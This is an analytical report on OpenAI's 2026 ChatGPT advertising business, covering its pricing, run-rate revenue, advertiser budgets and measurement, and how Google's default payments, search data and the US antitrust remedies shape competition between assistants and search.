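Advertisers on ChatGPT write "context hints" that describe the conversations they want to appear in, rather than buying keywords as they would on Google. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, says a hint doesn't guarantee a place in any particular conversation. The system also considers the wording of the ad and the page it links to, and it can use the user's earlier chats if they allow personalisation.

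The auction, which OpenAI describes as relevance-weighted and second-price, works much like Google's.

OpenAI runs the ad system on separate models and code from the ones that write ChatGPT's answers, so a fault in the ad system doesn't delay a reply. The company also says that ads never influence answers. The ad system still has to read the conversation to find a matching ad, but advertisers see only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

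In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A person who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors. These agents could bring to ChatGPT some of the sales talk that worked so well in the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, though only for people who had already clicked on an ad.

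### From $200,000 commitments to self-service

At launch, OpenAI charged $60 per thousand ad views and sold only to companies that would commit to spending at least $200,000. It then made the ads cheaper and easier to buy.

| Date in 2026 | How advertisers could buy | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | By the view, $200,000 minimum | US |
| April | By the view, minimum of $30,000 to $50,000 | US |
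| 5 May | Self-service in the US, no minimum, bids per click | Pilots outside the US planned or under way |
| 31 August | Self-service extended to India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa | More than 40 countries |
| October | A new visual format and more measurement tools | 89 countries |
| November | Through the ad-buying software of Magnite and PubMatic | |

The April minimum comes from TokenFeed's *OpenAI wants ad money*. In May OpenAI opened its self-service website, Ads Manager. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) pointed out that this matters most to small businesses that can't afford a big agency to buy their ads.

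OpenAI took on some of the advertisers' risk when it introduced bidding per click, which it announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). Suppose an ad gets 1,000 views and five clicks. At the launch price of $60 per thousand views, the advertiser owes $60, or $12 per click. At the price nine weeks later, $25 per thousand views, it owes $25, or $5 per click. If it bids $4 per click instead, it owes at most $20, and nothing if nobody clicks. By the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases.

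Advertisers can also bid for an outcome, such as purchases, and OpenAI's system then looks for people who seem likely to buy. Under the standard click-billing option, OpenAI still charges for each click, whether or not the person buys. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reported that OpenAI was planning to add an option to pay per action.

OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click, which is a lot for many shops. The shoe shop in the earlier example could afford $1 per click with a conversion rate of 2%, so it would need 8% to afford $4. ThoughtMetric's 2025 conversion rate for unpaid visitors from ChatGPT was 6.7%, and clicks on ads may well convert less often. These prices suit insurers and software companies better, because they earn more from each new customer.

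Even so, Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that consumer goods dominated the ads in the first detailed study of ChatGPT's ad system, which Emma Lurie and three colleagues published in August. Perhaps those advertisers wanted attention, or to learn how ChatGPT works, and didn't expect every click to earn back its cost.

### What the run rates add up to

OpenAI's public figures for its ad business are mostly run rates. The last column compares each one with $253 billion, which is four times Google's search revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

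| When | ChatGPT ads, run rate | Share of Google's search run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | 0.04% |
| 31 August | $1 billion | 0.4% |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | 0.8% |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | 1.2% |

OpenAI announced the August figure in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The last two figures come from EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), which reported remarks that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, made in early December.

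The $3 billion figure is much less reliable than the $1 billion one. OpenAI calculated the August run rate of $1 billion from a month of revenue, according to Channel Insider's *ChatGPT Ads Reach $1 Billion as OpenAI Expands Self-Service Access*, but Faisal reports that the December rate of $3 billion was based on Cyber Monday alone. A run rate of $3 billion is $8.2 million a day and $2 billion is $5.5 million, so the extra billion may represent only $2.7 million of additional sales on one of the busiest shopping days of the year.

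The 1.2% also overstates ChatGPT's size relative to Google, because it compares ChatGPT's best day with an average summer day at Google. Retailers spend more on Google around Cyber Monday too. The 0.8% is a better guide to the size of the business, at least until OpenAI publishes a figure for a quieter month.

Run rates can also give a rough total for the year, if revenue grew at a steady percentage rate between the announcements.

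| Period in 2026 | Run rate | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February to late March | Up to $100 million | $6 million |
| Late March to end of August | $100 million to $1 billion | $170 million |
| September to late November | $1 billion to $2 billion | $330 million |
| Late November to 31 December | $2 billion to $3 billion | $210 million to $320 million |
| Total | | About $720 million to $830 million |

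If revenue grew by the same number of dollars each week instead, the total would be about $80 million higher. Either way, OpenAI would earn about a third of the $2.5 billion it told investors to expect. OpenAI had earned less than $300 million in the first eight months of the year when its run rate reached $1 billion, though EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* described the $2.5 billion target as within closer reach at that point.

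The $1 billion run rate is based on money advertisers paid and excludes the free ad credits OpenAI has given many of them, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*. The credits could still have raised revenue indirectly. If the runner-up in an auction is using free credits, it can afford to bid more, and the winner then has to pay more in cash.

Growth came more from new advertisers than from bigger budgets. ChatGPT had just over 600 advertisers in March, according to Newswav's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*, and they spent an average of up to $167,000 a year each. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number at 20,000 in late August and more than 100,000 in October. Average spending was about $50,000 a year in August and at most about $20,000 in October, unless annualized revenue had passed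 $2 billion by then. Many of the new advertisers are small businesses, and some of the larger ones may only be trying the ads out.

### Why ChatGPT earns so little per query

OpenAI says that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many searches as Google. If its ads earn 1.2% as much as Google's, each ChatGPT search brings in about 6% of what a Google search does. At the $2 billion run rate, it brings in about 4%. The true gap is probably wider, because some of ChatGPT's ad revenue comes from conversations that OpenAI doesn't count as searches.

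ChatGPT shows ads less often than Google, but that explains only a little of this gap. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses, while roughly 20% of Google searches carry ads. If both rates hold for the searches OpenAI counts, a ChatGPT response with an ad earns only about one-eleventh as much as a Google search with ads. The rate for real conversations could be quite different, because Robinson's employer, the marketing company Evertune, chose the prompts, and the rate varied by topic. Only 6.7% of responses to prompts about games had ads.

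Google often shows several ads at once, but that doesn't explain an elevenfold gap either. In the app store that Rashid and Yoganarasimhan studied, six ads earned only 43% more than one.

People probably click on ChatGPT's ads much less often than on Google's. If an advertiser pays about the same whether it buys by the view or by the click, $25 per thousand views and $4 per click imply about six clicks per thousand views, or 0.6%. Seer found that people clicked on 6.3% of Google ads that appeared with an AI Overview, even after a steep fall in the click rate. ChatGPT's 0.6% is inferred from prices, and clicks may actually cost less than $4, which would make the rate higher. Still, an ad below a finished answer is easy to ignore, especially if the answer has already recommended a product.

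ChatGPT also has more ad space than it can fill. In the early US pilot, about 85% of eligible users could see ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day, according to WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort*. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI was still looking for advertisers for the unused space. More advertisers would fill some of it and make the auctions more competitive, so this part of the gap should shrink.

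Ad sales may also depend on who sees the ads, because some of the people advertisers most want to reach pay for a plan without them. Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. Simulated users may not behave much like real ones, but the result is bad news for a platform that wants to sell ads for expensive products.

How far revenue per query can rise depends on how many of ChatGPT's conversations have commercial value. OpenAI says roughly 20% of queries have direct commercial intent, according to the marketing agency Noble Studios, which is about the share of Google searches that carry ads. In the 2025 estimate that Kaiser and Schulze cite, only 2.1% of conversations involved products people could buy. The definitions differ, and insurance and software may count in only one of them. If OpenAI is right, it has many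 commercially valuable conversations but doesn't yet earn much from them. If the lower figure is closer, many of its ads must already appear beside conversations that have little to do with shopping.

### Ads on other assistants

Perplexity, an AI search company, tried ads before OpenAI did. The ads were sponsored follow-up questions, according to Growl's *ChatGPT ads are coming*. For example, a user who had asked about running shoes might see a suggested next question that a shoe brand had paid for. By May 2026, Perplexity also let users search for and buy products on its site, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*.

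Microsoft shows paid ads in Copilot, separate from the assistant's response. It doesn't report Copilot's ad revenue separately, so that revenue would be hard to distinguish from growth in Bing's. Google sells ads in AI Mode but had no plans in January to put them in its Gemini app, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Google may therefore lose ad revenue when someone asks Gemini a question instead of using Google Search, even though no rival gains anything.

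Meta uses conversations with its assistant to target ads in its other apps, so any gain appears in Facebook and Instagram revenue. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, told advertisers in August 2025 that companies would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from xAI's assistant, Grok.

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements the user didn't ask for. Advertisers therefore can't move their budgets from Google to Claude, even if users move their searches there.

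### Which budgets the money comes from

In May, Digiday found that advertisers were "still working out which budget to pull from". By September, several of the buyers who spoke to AdExchanger were treating ChatGPT as an experiment. Rajeev Nair of Lifesight, which measures advertising and was an early ChatGPT advertiser, expected the money to stay in "test" budgets until there was better evidence of what the ads achieve. Emil Dewy of the agency M+C Saatchi Performance thought advertisers would keep seeing ChatGPT as optional until they could aim its ads at a wider range of goals.

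The buyers' reasons for spending also sound like reasons to try ChatGPT rather than to leave Google. Monica Shukla of the agency Mile Marker said clients see "value in being early", before the space gets crowded. Scott Ensign of Butler/Till said buyers get excited about anything new, and compared ChatGPT to the streaming service Hulu in 2016. None of the buyers AdExchanger quotes describes cutting a search budget, but AdExchanger had asked what would make them spend more, not whether they had cut search budgets.

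A test budget can still take money from Google. Suppose a retailer spends $1 million a year on online ads, half of it on search, and reserves $50,000 for tests. If it reserves that much every year and picks ChatGPT this year, its search spending doesn't change. If it creates the test budget by cutting every channel by 5%, its search spending falls by $25,000, half of what ChatGPT gains. In either case, the retailer could truthfully tell a reporter that the money came from a test budget.

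Advertisers that buy ChatGPT ads through some of OpenAI's sales partners may be using money they would otherwise have spent on display ads, because these partners mainly handle ads on websites and other digital platforms. They include Magnite and PubMatic, and earlier partners such as Criteo and StackAdapt. Dewy, who works on programmatic media, also compares ChatGPT's users with those on "standard display channels", and finds that ChatGPT's users often show stronger intent.

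Small businesses, by contrast, may be paying for assistant ads with money they would otherwise have spent on search. Bidding for clicks in OpenAI's Ads Manager is very similar to bidding for them on Google. If a shop already advertises only on Google and Facebook, and can't afford to spend more in total, the money has to come from one of them. In August, OpenAI described small and medium-sized businesses as a "material share" of its ad business, but it didn't say how large a share.

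The Media Leader reports that search budgets are supplying much of AI search's growth, but that growth includes money that moved to Google's own AI products, so the report doesn't establish whether assistants are taking advertising revenue from search companies.

There are no reliable figures for the split, so the best available answer is a range. The table uses an assumed $800 million in ChatGPT ad revenue for 2026 and compares Google's possible loss with the $250 billion it made from search in its latest four reported quarters.

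| Share of ChatGPT's ad money that came from Google search | Google's loss in 2026 | Loss over a year at the $3 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $200 million (0.08%) | $750 million (0.3%) |
| Half | $400 million (0.16%) | $1.5 billion (0.6%) |
| All | $800 million (0.32%) | $3 billion (1.2%) |

Lower prices in Google's auctions could add slightly to these losses. But even the largest figure in the table would be hard to detect in a business whose annual growth rate fell by five percentage points between two quarters of 2026.

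### Do the ads bring extra sales?

Whether test budgets become permanent depends on results, and early reports were mixed. In late August, agencies complained on LinkedIn that they weren't getting results from ChatGPT's ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate several days later.

The announcement doesn't refute the complaint, because the number of advertisers grew fivefold between late August and October, and revenue could have risen even if many of the earlier ones had given up. The share of advertisers who keep spending after their first few months would be more informative. But people with poor results have more reason to post about them, and a bad campaign can be the agency's fault.

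Many of the complaints were about measurement. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights* reports that Zéa Hirsh of the agency Collective Measures said advertisers couldn't see what users were asking when their ads appeared. On Google, an advertiser can see many of the searches that triggered its ad and stop paying for the useless ones. Ensign said that OpenAI gave advertisers almost no guidance on writing context hints. Victor Batista of the agency Jellyfish wanted data on competitors so brands could tell whether their own results were good.

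OpenAI has since improved its measurement tools. In AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap*, Sebastian Bonnet of the Australian agency Impressive said that clients could now track impressions, clicks and conversions by brand and region, which let the agency make "a real performance case" for ChatGPT rather than just call it an interesting test. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced further measurement tools and partnerships in October.

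But counting purchases doesn't show how many the ad caused. If someone has already decided on a particular lamp, asks ChatGPT where to buy it and clicks on the maker's ad, the sale counts as a conversion even though the maker would probably have got it anyway. Measuring the sales an ad added takes a comparison like the one Home Depot ran with its search ads. Digiday notes that Google and Meta have had years to build such tests and independent checks, while OpenAI is only beginning.

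In an August success story from OpenAI, an online shop made three times as much in sales as it spent on ChatGPT ads over 28 days. Suppose the shop spent $100 on ads, sold $300 of goods and makes 40 cents on each dollar of sales before advertising. It earned $120, which is $20 more than the ads cost. But if a quarter of the buyers would have bought anyway, the ads produced only $225 of extra sales and $90 of profit before advertising, so the shop lost $10 on them. A threefold return looks modest, given that OpenAI presumably chose one of its better examples.

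In OpenAI's other, more encouraging example, a technology partner reported that more than 80% of the traffic from its ChatGPT ads came from new customers, who are less likely than existing customers to have bought without the ad. Shukla also told AdExchanger that ChatGPT conversations had driven extra sales for brands, but the article gives no figures.

Lifesight found that people visit a brand's website weeks or even months after researching the brand in ChatGPT, which suggests that ChatGPT can affect sales long after a conversation. The finding does not involve ads, and Lifesight sells the kind of measurement that would detect such delays. Lifesight needs about six months of data to estimate how an ad on one platform affects sales elsewhere, so businesses that began advertising when self-service opened in May would have had their first solid answers around November.

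### Top or bottom of the funnel?

Advertisers mostly want ChatGPT's ads to reach people who are ready to buy or close to it. Dewy told AdExchanger that ad buyers see generative AI search as a "mid-to-bottom funnel play". The popularity of bidding for clicks and purchases fits this, since advertisers that only want name recognition usually pay by the view.

But many of the ads appear much earlier in the process. In AdExchanger's examples, someone who asks how to structure a résumé sees an ad for the design tool Canva, and someone who wants recipe ideas sees one for grocery delivery (OpenAI used almost the same recipe example when it launched the ads). Neither person has asked for a product, so these ads resemble a banner on a recipe website more than an ad on a search for "grocery delivery". They can still lead to a sale quickly, because a person who has chosen a recipe may need the ingredients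 that evening.

This mismatch could explain some of the complaints about performance. An advertiser that expects clicks from people who are ready to buy will be disappointed by an ad beside a general question, even if that ad eventually brings in customers. The mismatch also affects which budgets ChatGPT can win. If ads beside conversations about résumés and recipes prove effective, OpenAI can take money from display and social media advertising. If they don't, it will depend more on conversations in which people compare products and prices, where its main competitor is Google.

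## Do default placements and search data protect Google's revenue?

Google's default placements and search data protect its revenue better against other search engines than against AI assistants. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT reached about a fifth of Google's search volume while Google was still the default on iPhones and most Android phones. But to replace Google as the default in the iPhone's browser, an AI company would have to match what Google pays Apple, and ChatGPT's ads don't earn nearly enough for that. A US court has banned Google's exclusive deals but still lets it pay for defaults, so the court's order is unlikely to shift much revenue before 2028.

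### How defaults and data work together

Phones and browsers come with a default search engine. Google pays browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers a share of its ad revenue to be that default. These payments, called traffic acquisition costs, reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all of Google's other search costs combined, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). That is about 18 cents for every dollar Google made from search ads that year.

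The government's brief in Google's appeal draws on findings the District Court made in 2024. About half of US searches went through defaults that Google's exclusive contracts covered. Another 20% went through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default. People rarely switched, and many didn't know they could. If the contracts ended, Google wouldn't lose all the searches they cover, because many people would pick it anyway.

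Google also has far more data than its rivals on what people search for and click on. It received nine times as many searches a day as all of them combined, and nineteen times as many on phones. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of data, which Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. Such data helps a search engine interpret misspelled queries, decide which pages to store and put the best ones first. It also shows which ads people click on and which they scroll past, so Google can choose ads that earn more from the same search.

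Default placements bring Google more searches, and the data from those searches helps improve its results and ads. That brings in more revenue, which Google can use to pay for further default placements. Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, could not overcome this advantage. It raised money, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries itself, but it closed within four years. The court attributed this partly to Neeva's lack of access to the best ways of reaching users. Bing did better in the Edge browser on Windows computers, where it was the default. The court found that the extra searches had made Bing's results there nearly as good as Google's.

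Google says it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. It says Apple and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, chose Google because it was best for their users and earned them the most. The government asks why, if no rival could have won the defaults, Google would pay $26 billion a year for them. Both sides may be partly right, since Google could have been the best choice at each renewal because earlier deals had kept its rivals short of data. The court also found that the payments discouraged Apple from launching its own search engine.

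### What an assistant can do without

ChatGPT attracted users without being a default search engine. In March 2025 Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and its own Gemini app about 140 million, according to the remedies decision of the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Gemini was far behind even though Google was paying Samsung to preinstall it and have it open when someone held down the phone's side key. That deal was only three months old, but the gap suggests that people will seek out an assistant they want.

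Defaults matter more for searches that people make out of habit. Someone who types "car insurance" into Safari's address bar gets Google and its ads, even if they use ChatGPT for other things. Assistant makers value such placements too. OpenAI has partnerships with Apple and T-Mobile, and Motorola agreed to preload Perplexity's app on new phones, though not on the home screen.

Search data is harder to do without. A Google executive testified that a chatbot would probably need a search index or retailers' databases to answer shopping questions. An assistant also benefits from data on which results and ads people found useful. ChatGPT's own conversations can provide some of this data, but few of them lead to a click on a link.

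### What the court ordered

In 2024 the District Court ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search, where it had 89% of the US market, and in the text ads beside the results. By the time Judge Amit Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025, AI had changed the case. No witness at the 2023 trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did.

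Mehta found that tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they used to get from search engines, but that chatbots were "not yet close to replacing" them. People didn't yet commonly use chatbots for commercial queries, so Google hadn't lost those searches. Google and Apple executives expected that to change, because commercial queries are the ones that make money. AI Overviews had increased Google searches in the US by 1.5% to 2%. All of this evidence predates ads in ChatGPT.

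| Proposed remedy | The court's decision |
|---|---|
| End exclusive deals | Yes. Partners can also offer rival search engines, browsers and assistants, and Google can't make payments depend on a placement lasting more than a year |
| Ban payments for defaults | No, but the court may reconsider |
| Make Google sell Chrome | No |
| Share search data with rivals | In part. Google must provide a one-time copy of some index data, and some data on users' searches and clicks |
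| Share advertising data | No |
| Supply rivals with search results and text ads | Yes, for five years |
| Disclose changes to ad auctions | Yes, if they are material |

The court refused to order the sale of Chrome because Google hadn't used the browser to impose its illegal restrictions. The court also found too little proof that Google's illegal conduct had caused its dominance. Breaking up a company requires stronger proof of that link than ordering it to share data.

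The court allowed Google's payments to continue mainly because a ban could hurt the companies that receive them. Mozilla feared that losing the money could put Firefox out of business. The rise of AI also made Judge Mehta more comfortable with the payments. He wrote that AI companies were already better placed to compete with Google than any search company, except perhaps Microsoft, had been in decades. He hoped this meant that Google wouldn't simply outbid them if they had better products.

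AI companies can receive Google's data too, if they become "Qualified Competitors". MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* lists the conditions, which include meeting data-security standards, agreeing to regular privacy audits and presenting a credible plan to compete in search or search ads. A company that qualifies can also use Google's search results for up to 40% of its queries in the first year, and a smaller share each year after that.

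Google will be paid for the data and these services. In principle, an assistant with unsold ad space, such as ChatGPT, could fill some of it with Google's text ads. Google would then earn money from people who had stopped using its search engine.

### Both sides have appealed

The court issued its final judgment on 5 December 2025. Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked for a pause in the data sharing, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* reports that Google wants the entire ruling overturned.

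The government is no longer asking for the sale of Chrome, but it has appealed against the decision to let Google keep paying for default placement. It argues that Mehta should have established whether competition could recover without a ban on payments before considering the harm a ban would do to Apple and others. The states that joined the case say Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

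Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that Google and the government jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026. The court usually rules about a year after a notice of appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). That would mean a ruling in January 2027, which looks too early if arguments take place in December or later. Even if the government wins later in 2027, the case would probably go back to Mehta for a new decision on payments.

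Progress on the existing order is also slow. Google has told the District Court that the government's demands go beyond what the court intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Europe's rules on search data

As written, the European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further than the US order. It requires Google to give other search engines fair access to anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, including data on paid results. A rival could therefore learn which ads people click on, which the US court decided not to make Google share. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what data Google must provide and whether companies that offer AI chatbots are entitled to it.

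The act gives this right to providers of search engines, so an assistant's claim depends on whether it counts as a search engine. ChatGPT's claim looks stronger since 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated it a "very large online search engine", as Shi and colleagues note. But the Commission did this under the Digital Services Act, a separate safety law that requires very large services to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. The designation doesn't establish that ChatGPT competes with Google, and it doesn't by itself give OpenAI a right to Google's data.

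The Digital Services Act could make ChatGPT's ad business easier to study. It requires very large search engines that show ads to publish a searchable archive of those ads. Such an archive for ChatGPT would let outsiders see who advertises on it in Europe.

### Apple's share of the money

Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022. According to MacTechNews' *Bremst Googles KI-Suche Apples Milliardengeschäft in der Dienste-Sparte?*, evidence from the antitrust case put Apple's share of the ad revenue from Google searches in Safari at 36%, although the current rate is secret. These figures imply that Safari searches brought in about $56 billion that year, about a third of Google's search revenue. The real amount could be lower if the $20 billion also covered searches elsewhere on Apple's devices.

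Apple therefore earns less when Google's search ads do badly. In November 2026, The Information's *How Apple Got Caught Up in Google Search Ads Slowdown* linked Google's weaker growth to a slowdown in Apple's services business, which includes the payments from Google. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple's ad business sets all-time record as Services gains 10% to $31.6bn* that services revenue grew 10% to $31.6 billion in the September quarter, and that Apple expects growth of 8% to 9% next quarter. Growth had been 12% in the June quarter.

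Google's payments to Apple probably explain less than half of that two-point drop in Apple's services growth. Analysts think Google still pays Apple about $20 billion a year, roughly a sixth of Apple's services revenue. If growth in the payments fell by five points, as growth in Google's search revenue did, Apple's services growth would fall by a sixth of that, or about 0.8 points. The effect would be larger if Google's search business did worse in Safari than elsewhere, which is possible because Apple's Eddy Cue testified in 2025 that Safari searches had begun to fall.

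Apple could look for another partner, but an AI company would struggle to match Google's payments. Suppose a Google search in Safari earns 6 cents, of which Apple gets about 2.2 cents. ChatGPT's ads earn roughly 4% to 6% as much per search, or about 0.3 cents. Even if OpenAI gave Apple all of that, Apple would lose more than four-fifths of its income from each search. OpenAI could use investors' money to make up the difference, but it would be gaining users at a heavy loss.

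AI Mode also reduces what Google offers Apple per query. In the earlier invented example, an AI Mode query earned 2.4 cents, so Apple would get just under 0.9 cents. That is a large reduction, but it is still about three times ChatGPT's total ad revenue per query.

Apple and Google are also becoming partners in AI. Apple runs some of its most demanding AI tasks on Google's servers, and MacTechNews mentions a rumoured price of $1 billion a year. Google may therefore keep a place on the iPhone even if users ask an assistant instead of searching in Safari.

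### Would a payment ban reduce Google's revenue?

A ban on payments for default placement could reduce Google's search revenue and still increase its profit. Suppose Google earns $100 from searches in Safari and pays Apple $36 of it, keeping $64. Without the payment, Google would come out ahead if it still earned more than $64 from Safari users.

| What happens | Google's search revenue | Payment to Apple | What Google keeps |
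|---|---|---|---|
| The current deal continues | $100 | $36 | $64 |
| Payments end, Apple keeps Google as the default | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Payments end, Apple switches, 80% of searches return to Google | $80 | $0 | $80 |
| Payments end, Apple switches, 50% of searches return to Google | $50 | $0 | $50 |

Alphabet reports search revenue before subtracting payments to partners. In the third row, it would therefore report a 20% fall in search revenue, even though Google would keep $16 more than before. Google would be worse off only if more than 36% of the searches disappeared.

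Cue testified that Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers, which makes the second row plausible at first. This was part of Mehta's reasoning, since a ban might save Google tens of billions of dollars and leave its position unchanged. The government's economist predicted that a ban could move up to 31% of searches to competitors, but Mehta found the estimate too speculative because it assumed that Apple and others would switch to a new default to keep earning money. The economist conceded that they might not switch immediately.

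If Google lost a default placement, an AI assistant wouldn't necessarily benefit. The court cites a study by Hunt Allcott and colleagues that modelled what would happen if Bing became the default in every desktop browser. In the model, Google's share fell significantly, and many people who preferred Google stayed with Bing because they never changed the setting. Advertising money would then move from Google to Bing. An assistant would gain from a ban only if Apple or Samsung sent it ordinary searches, including the many that are just the name of a website.

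The limits on Google's deals give its partners more freedom to switch, but without a ban on payments, they have little reason to do so. Apple can change its default search engine every year or choose a different one for private browsing. Mehta acknowledged, though, that partners would tend to stay with Google because it can pay more.

The data sharing will take longer to have an effect. A rival has to qualify for the data, receive it, improve its results and attract users before it can take advertising money from Google, all without Google's ad data. Even a successful rival is therefore unlikely to visibly affect Google's revenue in 2027.

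The requirement to disclose auction changes could matter sooner. The court found that Google had adjusted its ad auctions to raise prices, often by 5% to 15% at a time. If advertisers know about such changes in advance, Google may find it harder to raise prices to make up for clicks it loses to assistants.
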